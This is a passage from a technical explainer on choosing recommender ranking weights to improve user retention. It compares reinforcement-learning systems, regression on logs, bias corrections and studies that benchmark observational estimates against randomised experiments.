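where T is the time until the user returns and *s*′ and *a*′ belong to the first request of the next session. At earlier requests there is no waiting time to add and no discount, so the target is just the value at the next request. Over many updates, the waiting time works its way back through the whole session. The model that picks the weights then adjusts them to reduce Q.

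Kuaishou made several additions because return times are so noisy. RLUR divides the actual return time by a predicted one, so that it learns mainly from unexpected returns and absences. It uses separate policies for more and less active users. It also rewards watch time and interactions, with the same coefficient as return time, so the live gains can't be attributed to the return-time reward alone. In a simulator built from Kuaishou data, a version with only that reward achieved about half of the full system's improvement over the cross-entropy search.

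Changing weights at every request also reduces precision. If a session has ten requests with independent draws, high and low reply weights largely cancel out within it. Assuming the effects of the requests add up, the platform needs ten times as many sessions to measure the effect of raising the reply weight for a whole session with the same precision as it would if it drew weights once per session. But drawing at every request lets the platform learn whether the best weights differ from one moment to another.

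Confounding is limited because the system sets the weights from the logged state plus random noise that it generates, but changes in retention over time could still introduce some. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *AURO*, found that the average chance of a user returning the next day on a short-video platform was about 70 per cent in one week and 81 per cent in the next. If a system retrains between two such weeks, the difference might be mistaken for an effect of the new weights.

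AURO, their successor to RLUR, adds a component that helps the policy detect shifts in user behaviour. It also explores more cautiously, by generating several candidate weight sets in a promising direction and trying the one with the best predicted value. In a two-week test with an average of 25 million active users a day, its seven-day return rate was 0.0138 per cent higher than RLUR's, with a margin of 0.0089. The gain is significant if that margin is a 95 per cent interval, but not if it is a standard error. Another algorithm in the same test gained 0.0123 per cent, so the test provides little evidence about which of the two is better.

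### When a policy leaves the data

The critic's predictions are reliable only for weights like those in the log. An algorithm that searches for the highest prediction tends to find weights whose results the critic overestimates, and the log has no data on those weights to correct the error.

Zhang and colleagues saw this at Tencent when TD3, a standard algorithm, learnt from the log to choose extreme weights far outside the data. Its value estimates kept growing instead of converging. They judged it too harmful to try on real users. Their own method generates candidate weights similar to the logged ones and allows only small changes to them.

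The quality of the exploration matters more when the system stays close to the logged data. When Tencent trained the system only on fully random draws, app time rose by 0.86 per cent over Bayesian optimisation, but the rate of positive interactions fell by 1.28 per cent. When half the data came from small variations around the current best weights, app time rose by 2.2 per cent and the rate of positive interactions by 9.1 per cent. This is a practical reason to concentrate draws near the weights a platform might actually use, provided some draws still fall further away.

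### Newer systems and their rewards

Some recent systems drop the critic. For each request, they generate a group of weight sets, score the ranking each would produce, and shift the policy towards the higher-scoring sets. Hong and colleagues use this approach in Kuaishou's marketplace, drawing weights from a Dirichlet distribution so that they are never negative and add up to 1. Their reward combines clicks and orders with model predictions, so it doesn't target retention.

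*SaFRO* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes return visits in the reward for Kuaishou's video search. A search scores zero for satisfaction if the user immediately rephrases it. Otherwise, half the score depends on how soon the user searches again, relative to their usual habits, and half on whether they search the next day. The full reward also includes engagement and penalties for irrelevant results.

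Because a user sees only one of the rankings in each group, a model has to predict the satisfaction score for the rest. Kuaishou trained that model on search logs, so if its predictions count a habit of loyal users as an effect of the ranking, the policy will learn the same error. Comparing more weight sets doesn't correct the error, since the same model scores them all.

A two-month live test on 10 per cent of search traffic offers some reassurance. The share of users who searched again the next day rose steadily relative to an older system that optimised engagement. Zhou and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant but show it only as a curve. Rephrased searches fell by 0.319 per cent. *UniRec* (2026), which replaced the formulas at two ranking stages in Kuaishou's recommendations, reports 0.189 per cent more active users in the final week of its test.

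The choice of reward matters as much in advertising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System* (2025) describes a Pinterest system that adjusts ad-ranking weights to raise revenue plus an estimate of value to users. When Pinterest removed that estimate from the reward, revenue rose but engagement generally fell.

In *DCEO*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) train a model on ordinary search logs from Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, without deliberate randomisation. The model chooses ranking weights that should raise each customer's spending over four days. In a 41-day test, sales were 0.36 per cent higher than with the previous formula. But the model's estimate of cause and effect is valid only if the recorded user features capture the main factors that influence both the rankings' scores and later spending. The researchers acknowledge that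 unobserved factors may bias the estimate, and suggest randomly varying how strongly the learnt score counts in the ranking.

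## Estimating weights from observational data, and how the bias arises

DCEO, the Taobao system, learns from non-randomised logs. The platform can therefore get a first estimate without running an experiment or giving anyone a worse feed, and it can use years of behaviour from every user. But it is hard to separate the effect of engagement on retention from everything else that makes people both engage and return.

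### From logs to weights

The simplest procedure is a regression with one row per user. The analyst counts each user's clicks, replies and other actions in one month, *E*₁ to *E*ₖ, and the days the user is active in the next month, *Y*. Least squares then finds the best-fitting coefficients in

*Y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*E*₁ + … + *b*ₖ*E*ₖ + error

A reply coefficient of 0.08 means that, among users with the same number of other actions, those who made one more reply were active for 0.08 more days on average. The platform then uses the coefficients as ranking weights:

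score = Σ *b*ⱼ × P(actionⱼ)

This score would be the post's expected retentiveness if the coefficients were the true causal effects of the actions and if posts affected retention only through those actions. The second condition is doubtful, since people can enjoy a post without taking any of those actions. Even where it holds, the coefficients usually aren't the true causal effects.

ShareChat originally used a variant of this approach, searching for the weights whose scores correlated best with retention. If the analyst sums the score over all of a user's actions, this search and the regression give the same ranking, because no weighted sum of the counts correlates more strongly with *Y* than the one with the least-squares coefficients.

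### Why the estimates are so precise

The standard error of the reply coefficient is roughly

σ / (*s*√*N*)

where σ is the standard deviation of retention that the regression leaves unexplained, *s* is the standard deviation of replies between users with the same other actions, and *N* is the number of users. If σ is 10 days, *s* is 5 replies and *N* is 100 million, the standard error is 0.0002 days. Those users may generate tens of billions of logged events, but each has only one value of retention per month, so the number of users matters more than the number of events.

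An experiment on the same 100 million people would be far less precise than the regression. Suppose a higher reply weight raises the average from 5 replies a month to 5.1 and changes nothing else. With half the users in each arm, the difference in active days has a standard error of 0.002. Dividing by the extra 0.1 replies gives a standard error of 0.02 days per reply, 100 times that of the regression. The experiment would need 10,000 times as many users to match the regression's precision.

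The regression is more precise because people naturally differ so much. Some never reply and others reply every day, whereas a change in weights changes each person's behaviour only slightly. But whatever causes those natural differences may also affect retention.

Lewis, Rao and Reiley (2015), in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, argue that researchers should be suspicious of claims that an observational method is more precise than an experiment. In their typical example, a profitable campaign explains only 0.00054 per cent of the variance in customers' spending, so an unmeasured factor that explains 0.01 per cent could easily outweigh it. The effect of a single reply is almost as hard to study. If a reply adds 0.08 active days, and active days have a standard deviation of 10, then the difference between equal groups with and without that reply explains 0.0016 per cent of the variance.

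### Omitted-variable bias

Suppose that retention depends on clicks *C*, replies *R* and the user's attachment to the platform *A*, which nobody measures:

*Y* = β₀ + β_c*C* + β_r*R* + γ*A* + ε

Here β_c and β_r are the true effects of a click and a reply, γ is the effect of attachment, and ε is unrelated to the other three. Attached users click and reply more, so the actions partly predict attachment:

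*A* = δ₀ + δ_c*C* + δ_r*R* + *v*

By construction, *v* is uncorrelated with clicks and replies. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

*Y* = (β₀ + γδ₀) + (β_c + γδ_c)*C* + (β_r + γδ_r)*R* + (γ*v* + ε)

The last bracket is uncorrelated with clicks and replies, so a regression that omits attachment estimates β_c + γδ_c and β_r + γδ_r. The bias in each coefficient is γδ, the effect of attachment on retention (γ) times the extra attachment that one more click or reply predicts (δ). Statisticians call this Cochran's formula and economists call it the omitted-variable bias formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022).

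In the earlier example, item A has a click probability of 0.30 and a reply probability of 0.01, and item B has 0.20 and 0.03. Suppose a click truly adds 0.01 active days and a reply adds 0.08. Let γ be 1, δ_c be 0.05 and δ_r be 0.03, so attachment adds 0.05 to the click estimate and 0.03 to the reply estimate.

| | Click | Reply | Reply-to-click ratio | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
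| True effects | 0.01 | 0.08 | 8 | 0.0038 | 0.0044 |
| Estimates from the logs | 0.06 | 0.11 | 1.8 | 0.0191 | 0.0153 |

The estimated weights rank A first, along with every other post that has the same advantage in clicks, although B should rank first. If both coefficients have a standard error of 0.0002 and their errors are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.82 to 1.85. With 100 times as many users, the interval would be a tenth as wide but still centred on 1.83, because γδ doesn't depend on *N*.

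Bias doesn't change the ranking if it inflates every coefficient by the same percentage, but there is no particular reason to expect that. If the true effects are 0.01 for a click and 0.08 for a reply, adding 0.01 to the click estimate and 0.08 to the reply estimate would double both and leave the ratio at 8. Bias can also overstate the value of replies relative to clicks. Adding 0.01 and 0.15 instead would raise the ratio to 11.5, so the platform can't correct for attachment just by giving replies more weight than the regression suggests.

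### Four ways the logs mislead

**Differences between users.** Attachment is one of many lasting traits that affect both engagement and retention. Others include having friends on the platform, working in a job that involves social media, and having a lot of spare time. The bias from these traits can even reverse the sign of an estimate. When Yahoo ran advertisements for a large retailer, people who browsed Yahoo more saw more of the advertisements but tended to buy less from the retailer regardless of the advertising. Comparing people who saw the campaign with people who didn't made it look harmful, although Lewis and colleagues report that the randomised comparison pointed to a gain.

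**Differences between one user's sessions.** On a free Saturday, a user may click and reply more than on a busy Tuesday, and come back in the evening, whichever posts they see. Mood, illness and public events can have similar effects. During a major football tournament, for example, fans may reply and return more because there are matches to discuss.

Lewis and colleagues call the general pattern "activity bias" and show it in a one-day advertising campaign on Yahoo's home page. Searches related to the brand roughly doubled that day among people who saw the advertisement, but they rose almost as much in the control group, which saw an unrelated advertisement. People had to be online to see either advertisement, and people who are online more on a given day do more of everything online.

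Bias can arise from reverse causation, where a user's plan to return leads them to engage. Someone may save a recipe because they already plan to come back and cook it at the weekend, or start a conversation because they expect to continue it tomorrow. The action appears before the return in the logs, even though the user already intended to return when they took it.

In *Save, Revisit, Retain*, Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) found that Pinterest users who went back to a saved image sooner were active on more days over the following month. They caution that this doesn't show that revisiting makes people more active, since active people may revisit sooner anyway.

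**Selection by the ranker.** Logs contain responses only to posts that the ranker showed. This can distort the estimates even when users do not differ. Suppose that a likely reply and a friendship with the author each add one unit of retentiveness and are unrelated among the candidates. The ranker shows every post with at least one of the two.

| Reply likely | Author is a friend | Retentiveness | Shown |
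|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | No |
| Yes | No | 1 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 1 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | Yes |

If the four kinds of post are equally common, candidates with a likely reply have an average retentiveness of 1.5 and the others 0.5, and the difference of 1 is the true effect. Among the posts shown, the averages are 1.5 and 1, so the apparent effect is half the true one. This happens because posts without a likely reply were shown only if a friend wrote them, and friendship also raises retentiveness. If friendship added 3 units instead of 1, the averages among shown posts would be 2.5 and 3, and a likely reply would appear to reduce retention.

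Including friendship in the regression gives the right answer here. But a production ranker has hundreds of adjustments, and omitting one that matters for retention can cause the same kind of bias. Selection also makes published correlations hard to interpret. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that low-quality content had significantly higher predicted engagement, but Cunningham points out that the leaked document describing this finding doesn't make clear whether the analysis covered all available posts or only those people saw. Cunningham and colleagues add that comparing the average quality of ranked and chronological feeds doesn't settle how engagement relates to quality either, because the ranked feed uses quality scores as well as engagement.

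### Controlling for what the platform can measure

The usual first remedy is to add control variables, such as each user's activity in earlier months, age, country and number of friends. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, this is equivalent to predicting each user's replies from the controls and the other actions, then regressing retention on the part of the replies that the prediction misses. Analysts often describe this as holding past activity constant, but the textbook stresses that it is only algebra. Nobody has held anything constant, and the unpredicted part may still come from free time or from attachment that past activity doesn't capture.

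Controls would have to work very well to correct the ranking in the example. The next table assumes that they remove the same share of the bias from both coefficients.

| Share of bias removed | Click estimate | Reply estimate | Ratio | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.060 | 0.110 | 1.8 | A |
| 50% | 0.035 | 0.095 | 2.7 | A |
| 80% | 0.020 | 0.086 | 4.3 | A |
| 90% | 0.015 | 0.083 | 5.5 | B |
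| 100% | 0.010 | 0.080 | 8.0 | B |

The estimated weights are in the correct order only when the controls remove more than about 86 per cent of the bias. A small bias can distort an action's weight more easily when the action's true effect is weak, and the click's true effect is small here.

Adding controls can make the estimate worse. If replying leads people to spend longer in the app, and that extra time brings them back, then controlling for time spent in the same month removes part of the effect the platform wants to measure. Controls measured before the engagement are safer.

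**Matching** pairs each user who replied often with one who has a similar history but replied rarely, then compares their retention. It doesn't assume that every relationship is linear, and it shows when some frequent repliers have no comparable partner. But it removes only differences that the platform has measured. Even if two users have the same history, something made one of them reply more this month, and it may also have brought that user back.

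### Comparing users with themselves

A regression with user fixed effects compares each user's months with that user's own average. For user *i* in month *t*, it uses

*Y*ᵢₜ − *Ȳ*ᵢ = Σ *b*ⱼ(*E*ᵢⱼₜ − *Ē*ᵢⱼ) + error

where the bars are averages over the user's months. Anything about the person that stays the same, measured or not, cancels out. That includes stable attachment, so this is a much stronger remedy for differences between users than a list of controls.

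Comparing each user's months with one another does not remove bias from things that change over time. A user who has a month off work engages more and returns more than in their other months. A user who is losing interest first replies less and then leaves, and the regression attributes the departure to the missing replies. People who sign up and leave within a single month have no other month to compare, although a platform would particularly like to know why they left.

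For the retail campaign in Yahoo's advertising data, Lewis and colleagues compared each group's change in purchases over time and got an estimate close to the experimental one, because heavy browsers had also bought less before the campaign. The same comparison would have failed for the one-day campaign, because the burst of searches happened on the day people saw the advertisement.

### Natural experiments

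A natural experiment uses a change in what users see that happens for reasons unrelated to them. An item going out of stock or a temporary fault in one part of the app might provide such a change. If the change is unrelated to the users affected, it removes the bias from attachment, free time and intentions.

Lahiri, Jumde and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search*, use this idea at Amazon. They compare shoppers who make the same search on the same day from the same area but get results of different quality, for example because of a change in supply. They estimate how much quality in each part of the page affects spending over the next 12 weeks, beyond its link with short-term outcomes. The calculation has three steps:

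1. Subtract the averages for each search and postcode.
2. Predict the remaining variation in both quality and spending from each customer's history, and keep what the predictions miss.
3. Regress the leftover spending on the leftover quality.

This method, called double machine learning, fits the predictions on one part of the data and applies them to another, which prevents overfitting from distorting the result. It still requires the leftover differences in quality to be as good as random. Lahiri and colleagues say that this holds exactly for differences that came from experiments and only approximately for those from supply shocks. Two shoppers who type the same words may want different things, and if Amazon personalises their results accordingly, the difference in quality is not random.

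They used the estimates to decide how much it matters that a branded search, such as "Nike shoes", returns results from that brand. Weights based on clicks were 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 for the top, middle and bottom of the page, while those based on 12-week spending were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.

In a one-month A/B test, the click-based weights raised revenue by 0.04 per cent over the existing system and the spending-based weights raised it by 0.05 per cent. Long-term revenue fell by 0.001 per cent with the click-based weights and rose by 0.005 per cent with the spending-based weights. Lahiri and colleagues describe all these differences as statistically significant, but don't report a test of one set of weights against the other. Both new versions also had extra features, so the gain over the existing system isn't due to the weights alone.

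Applying the method to ranking weights would be harder. An outage that reduces replies probably reduces likes and time spent too, so a platform would need several unrelated natural experiments to separate the effects. The estimates would also be less precise. If only 1 per cent of the variance in replies comes from such events, the standard error is ten times as large as in a regression that uses all the variance.

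### Putting a limit on the bias

When no remedy is fully convincing, an analyst can calculate how much hidden bias would change the decision. In the example, B ranks first when a reply is worth more than five clicks. If the reply estimate of 0.11 is correct, B ranks first only if the true value of a click is below 0.022, which would mean the click estimate is too high by more than 0.038.

*Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends this kind of sensitivity analysis to estimates from machine learning. The analyst judges the most that omitted variables could plausibly explain, and the method turns that judgement into a bound on the bias, which is only as reliable as the judgement. For ranking weights, the bound could well be so wide that it allows either order of A and B. The platform would then at least know that it can't determine the order from the logs.

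### ShareChat's starting weights

Jeunen and colleagues don't report how ShareChat's correlational weights performed before engineers tuned them by hand. They consider this manual tuning effective because it measures live performance directly, but inefficient and costly given the number of possible weight sets. Their tests used the tuned weights as the baseline, so the results don't show how far the correlational weights were from the best weights.

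### Asking users whether they will return

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's attempt to find a better signal than clicks or likes. Just after a recommended video, Meta asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it, and collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries. The question appeared at random, including after videos people had skipped, so the answers cover content that produced no engagement. The researchers then weighted the answers so that respondents resembled the wider population in age, region, activity and time on the platform.

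In the logs, the survey answers helped to predict who would come back the next day. Bakhshi and colleagues added the survey answer to a baseline model that already used 28 days of history and the same day's activity. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen returning user above a randomly chosen non-returning one. The AUC rose from 0.830 to 0.860, and from 0.63 to 0.70 for people with little history. Two other survey questions, on whether the video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests, gave no significant improvement.

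This is good evidence that the answer contains information missing from the engagement logs, but weaker evidence that showing people videos they rate highly makes them return. The question is about whether people intend to come back, so someone who opens the app every morning may answer "very likely" about almost any video. That answer would improve the prediction but contain little information about the video.

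In the A/B test, Meta used a model to predict how each user would answer the survey about each video. It boosted videos with a predicted probability of a positive answer above 0.76 and demoted those below 0.38. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030 per cent (±0.026), reports of content fell by 1.36 per cent, and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6 per cent.

The test showed a small gain in visits and a clearer reduction in unwelcome content. It did not include a version based on either of the other survey questions, so the advantage of asking about return visits has been shown only for prediction. Bakhshi and colleagues also note that two weeks is too short to establish an effect on long-term value.

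### Predicting and causing at Taobao

DCEO builds the difference between prediction and causation into its training. For each user, the system averages the scores of the items shown that day to get a proxy metric *P*. It adjusts *P* to a standard 100 items because raw counts can mislead. If people see fewer items they dislike, they may browse more, so the total number of dislikes rises even as the rate falls.

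DCEO's critic predicts the user's spending over four days from *P* and the user's features. One version of DCEO chooses weights that make predicted spending high, which favours scores that identify big spenders. The main version chooses weights for which a 5 per cent increase in *P* produces the largest predicted increase in spending.

In the logs, the estimated gain from that 5 per cent increase was 2.2 per cent with the predictive version and 3.1 per cent with the causal one. Adding a term that stabilises training raised the estimate to 5.3 per cent. But the same critic guides the choice of weights and produces these estimates, so an error in it could affect both.

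Session-level confounding is a likely source of error. The critic's inputs include the user's profile and purchase history but not that day's searches. Someone who has decided to buy a particular phone and searches for it will get items with high predicted purchase rates and then spend money. The critic may attribute the spending to the scores.

The weights also depend heavily on the chosen goal. Zhang and colleagues report that the click prediction received 99.9 per cent of the total weight when the goal was clicks over four days, 53 per cent when it was purchases and 40 per cent when it was sales. None of these goals is retention, and the weights that maximise four-day sales could be quite different from those that maximise the number of shoppers who return the next year.

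In the A/B test, clicks and sales each rose by 0.36 per cent and purchases by 0.12 per cent, so the complete system worked better than the one it replaced. The test had no arm for the predictive version, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't validate the 5.3 per cent estimate.

### Using logs to choose what to test

Logs play a smaller role in Pinterest's work on downstream rewards, published in July 2026. A downstream reward is credit for what a recommendation leads to later, such as a series of saves in the same session. Wang and colleagues used logs to decide which later behaviours to reward, and set the ranking weights separately.

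They searched the logs for behaviour on a single day that preceded a lasting rise in activity among people who had rarely visited. They expanded 174 basic measures into about a thousand, then trained a model that predicted the rise with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.70. They also compared two ways of adjusting the measures. One expresses each measure as a percentile of the user's own history. The other divides actions by the number of items seen, then subtracts the user's recent typical rate.

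| Behaviour | Association, as a percentile of the user's history | Association, per item seen |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on Pins | Positive | Negative |
| Light engagement with many topics | Positive | Negative |
| Deep engagement with many topics | Positive | Positive |
| Exploring related Pins | Positive | Positive |
| Saves | Positive | Positive |

As in the earlier example, people who browse longer see more Pins and click more of them, so total clicks mostly reflect how much they browsed. Both adjustments compare users with themselves, which controls for stable differences between people. An unusually free day or a new project, such as planning a wedding, could still increase both saves and later visits.

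Wang and colleagues also found that sessions continued for longer after a save, and that people came back sooner after longer sessions. They describe these links as observational rather than causal.

The A/B tests ran on the home feed for three to four weeks. Rewarding recommendations that led to downloads and screenshots later in the session raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36 per cent and weekly active users by 0.1 per cent. Rewarding engagement with new interests raised the number of such sessions by 0.1 per cent.

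The logs were a less reliable guide to the penalty for quickly abandoned Pins, since the one-second threshold that backfired among less frequent users had come from the same kind of offline analysis. Wang and colleagues don't report testing any behaviour that the screening rejected, so it isn't clear how well the screening separates useful signals from useless ones.

Jiang and colleagues took a similar approach with saved Pins. About 9 per cent of saves led to a click on the saved Pin within a week, which made revisits common enough for a model to predict. Pinterest added the predicted probability of a save followed by a revisit to its ranking formula and tuned the weight. In a two-month A/B test with 24 million users, the number of active users rose by 0.1 per cent. This supports rewarding content that people save and revisit, regardless of how much of the original correlation arose because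 active users come back sooner anyway.

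## Tests of observational estimates against experiments

Researchers measure the bias that remains in observational estimates after the usual adjustments by estimating the same effect twice, once from a randomised experiment and once from adjusted observational data. If both estimates cover the same kind of people, treatment and outcome, any gap beyond chance is bias that the adjustments did not remove.

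The main published comparisons involve a Windows feature, Facebook advertising and links shared by friends. None of them estimates ranking weights.

### A Windows feature that some users chose

In December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random 2.6 per cent of about 435,000 computers and made it unavailable on the rest. In a separate sample of about 445,000 computers, 4.5 per cent of users had already turned the feature on themselves. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, tried to recover the experimental result from the second sample. They studied a general measure of performance and a yes-or-no outcome that the feature was meant to change. Microsoft keeps the details of both outcomes confidential.

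| Estimated effect of the feature | General measure | Targeted outcome (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Users who chose it compared with the rest, unadjusted | 1.208 | −53 |
| Same comparison, adjusted | 0.206 | −54 |
| Experiment | 0.210 | −43 |

For the general measure, adjustment removed almost all the bias. Young and Dillon first dropped computers whose users were very unlikely to adopt the feature, because few adopters were comparable to them. This removed 32 per cent of the sample and cut the raw difference from 1.208 to 0.552. They then used device usage, past engagement, region and hardware to predict both who would adopt the feature and how each computer would perform. Their preferred estimator combines the two predictions and is consistent if either model is correct.

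The estimates depended heavily on how well the prediction models fit. The worst-fitting models did no better than the raw comparison, and a random forest with default settings gave an estimated effect of −55. An analyst can avoid relying on a poorly fitting model, without running an experiment, by checking how well each model predicts data it hasn't seen.

The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experimental figure is also adjusted. Before any adjustment or trimming, the experimental estimate was 0.433. Low-engagement computers made up 11.5 per cent of those that received the feature and 15.2 per cent of those that didn't, a gap of more than ten standard errors, which chance can't plausibly explain. Perhaps rarely used computers were less likely to receive the feature. Whatever the cause, the benchmark depends partly on the adjustments it is supposed to test. The comparison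 is also imprecise, because the difference between the two estimates has a margin of roughly ±0.19, nearly as large as the effect.

For the targeted outcome, adjustment barely changed the estimate, which remained 11 points too large. Young and Dillon suspect that an unmeasured factor influenced both adoption and this outcome.

### Could the analyst have known?

Young and Dillon applied the kind of sensitivity analysis described earlier, which limits the bias from an unmeasured factor to

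|bias| ≤ |ρ| × C_Y × C_D × S

C_Y measures how much of the unexplained variation in the outcome the hidden factor accounts for, and C_D measures how much the factor improves the prediction of who gets the treatment. ρ is the correlation between the factor's effects on the outcome and on the treatment, and S is a scale that the analyst calculates from the data.

With ρ set at 0.5, a hidden factor that explained about 1.3 per cent of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome could reduce the general effect to zero. For the targeted effect, it would have to explain about 75 per cent. The analysis therefore made the general estimate look fragile although it was accurate, and the targeted estimate look safe although it was too large by a quarter. The targeted estimate looked safe because it was so large that hardly anything could have reduced it to zero. A hidden factor as strong as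 device usage was for the general measure would have moved the targeted estimate by only about one point, but the actual error was 11 points.

Another check compared computers without the feature in the two samples and found no detectable difference in either outcome. This suggests the samples were comparable, but it can't show whether adopters differed from non-adopters in unmeasured ways. The best warning was that the measured characteristics predicted the targeted outcome among adopters barely better than chance (AUC 0.54).

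Young and Dillon recommend testing against values other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. For ranking weights, the value to test against is the ratio at which two posts swap places, such as five clicks to one reply in the earlier example.

### Facebook advertising

When an advertiser runs an experiment, Facebook randomly divides the target audience into an eligible group, who can see the advertisements, and a control group, who can't. Some eligible people never see them, because they don't open the app or other advertisers win the auctions. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2018) first used the control groups to calculate the effects of 15 campaigns. They then estimated the effects without the control groups by comparing eligible people who had seen the advertisements with those who hadn't, as an advertiser without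 an experiment would have to do.

The data covered 500 million user-experiment observations. The adjustments used age, gender, Facebook activity, neighbourhood census data and a score that summarised thousands of behavioural variables. The table shows the "lift" for six of the campaigns, which is the percentage increase in purchases among people who saw the advertisements. The estimates in the adjusted column come from comparing people with a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisements.

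| Campaign | Unadjusted lift | Adjusted lift | Experimental lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 392% | 7% | 9% |
| 4 | 316% | 99% | 73% |
| 1 | 217% | 94% | 30% |
| 5 | 678% | 306% | 450% |
| 15 | 126% | −13% | 2% |
| 9 | 4,074% | 1,724% | 2% |

In half of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. The behavioural score generally helped more than the census or activity data, and no statistical method was consistently best.

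An advertiser would probably have distrusted a lift of 1,724 per cent, but might have found 94 per cent for campaign 1 reasonable. The usual check, whether the matched groups are similar on the measured variables, wouldn't have helped, because people who had and hadn't seen the advertisements were similar in every campaign, including those with the worst errors. Gordon and colleagues also calculated how informative a missing variable would have to be to remove the remaining bias. A variable as informative as the census data would have been enough for campaign 4, but campaign 9 would have needed one with five to ten times the explanatory power of all the available data.

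*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether better data and newer methods would solve the problem. It repeated the comparison with 663 experiments and over 5,000 variables per user, including Facebook's own prediction of how likely each person was to respond. The paper estimated effects with double machine learning, the method Amazon applied to its search pages, and with a form of matching on the predicted chance of exposure.

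| Outcome | Median lift in experiments | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Double machine learning usually reduced the error of a raw comparison, but not by enough. Depending on the type of outcome, it removed at least 80 per cent of the error in only 20 to 42 per cent of cases. In 16 to 21 per cent of cases, it left the error unchanged or increased it.

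The relative errors were largest where the true effects were small. For final steps, the median error of double machine learning was 77 per cent of the true lift in the tenth of cases with the largest positive lifts, and over 18,000 per cent in the tenth with the smallest. Dividing by a lift close to zero exaggerates this contrast, but the typical error in the cases with the smallest lifts was still 35 percentage points.

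Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook chooses an advertisement at each auction using information that it doesn't keep for later analysis. A platform studying its own feed could do better by logging the predictions and scores of every candidate post at every request. That would help account for how the ranker selects posts, but the log still wouldn't record outside influences on a user's behaviour, such as having the day off.

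### Links shared by friends

The most encouraging comparison comes from Facebook's News Feed. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, studied whether seeing a friend share a link makes people share it too. For a small random set of user-link pairs, Facebook hid friends' posts containing the link. People shared the link 0.130 per cent of the time when they saw such a post and 0.019 per cent of the time when Facebook hid it, so seeing a post made sharing 6.8 times as likely.

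Eckles and Bakshy then replaced the randomised control group with 677 million ordinary cases in which the user hadn't seen a friend share the link. People tend to have friends with similar interests, so those who saw a friend share a link were already more likely to share it themselves.

| Adjustment | Estimated increase in sharing |
|---|---|
| None | 28.5 times |
| Demographics, general Facebook activity and past link sharing | 20.0 times |
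| The above, plus past shares from the same website | 8.8 times |
| The above, plus past shares from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 times |
| Experiment | 6.8 times |

Adjusting for how often the person had recently shared links from the same website reduced the bias far more than adjusting for any other variable. Adjusting for all the variables removed 97 per cent of the bias, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance. An analyst could have chosen the sharing variable in advance, since past sharing from a website is an obvious sign of interest in it. But for the websites that had been least popular before the study, few people had any relevant history, and all the adjusted estimates remained about as biased as the raw one.

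The outcome was also unusually well suited to observational estimation. Almost nobody shares a given link without seeing it first, so there was little baseline behaviour to mistake for an effect. Even the unadjusted estimate was only 13 per cent too high when measured as a difference in percentage points instead of a ratio (0.126 against 0.111). Retention, by contrast, has a high baseline. If 60 per cent of users return the next day whatever they see, pre-existing differences between users can easily be much larger than the effect of a post.

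### What this means for ranking weights

Platforms have the kind of data that worked for Eckles and Bakshy. Their records of how often each user replied, clicked and returned in earlier months are closely related to the behaviour they want to explain. In the earlier example with items A and B, estimates from the logs ranked the posts correctly once controls removed more than about 86 per cent of the bias. Removing 97 per cent would give a reply-to-click ratio of 7.0, close to the true value of 8. If the controls did only as well as double machine learning usually did in the advertising study, the platform would probably still rank the posts incorrectly.

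Even removing 97 per cent of the bias may not be enough when the effect is small. Suppose people who reply are 10 percentage points more likely to return the next day than people who don't, and replying causes only 0.2 of those points. The other 9.8 points are bias. Removing 97 per cent of that bias leaves 0.29 points, so the estimate is 0.49 points, about two and a half times the true effect.

If every action's coefficient were two and a half times too large, the ranking would not change, because it depends only on the coefficients' ratios. But the advertising results give little reason to expect the errors to be equal. With the same data and method, the adjusted estimate was about a third too low for campaign 5, three times too high for campaign 1 and hundreds of times too high for campaign 9. These campaigns had different advertisers and audiences, so errors for several actions on one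 platform might be more alike. However, replies, clicks and saves attract different users at different moments, so their biases may also differ.

The bias was less erratic in the Windows data. When Young and Dillon divided computers into groups, the observational estimates ranked the groups' effects on the targeted outcome correctly but understated the differences between them. The largest average effect was about 2.0 times the smallest in the experiment (46 points against 23), but only about 1.4 times in the observational data (56 against 41). A similar error in ranking weights would still give the most valuable action the largest weight, but too little relative to the others.

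The closest evidence on long-term outcomes is less encouraging. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month experiment at Pandora, a music streaming service, that varied how many advertisements listeners heard. Observational estimates of the long-term effects, including some that used rich controls and fixed effects, were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Biased estimates can still lead to good decisions. At the workshop Sigerson and colleagues describe, participants from two organisations said that long-term predictions built from observational data usually supported the same launch decisions as the actual results. They also warned that such comparisons often have too little statistical power to detect when the predictions fail. Choosing weights also requires more information than a launch decision, because it depends on the relative sizes of many effects and not, as a launch decision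 usually does, only on the sign of one overall effect.

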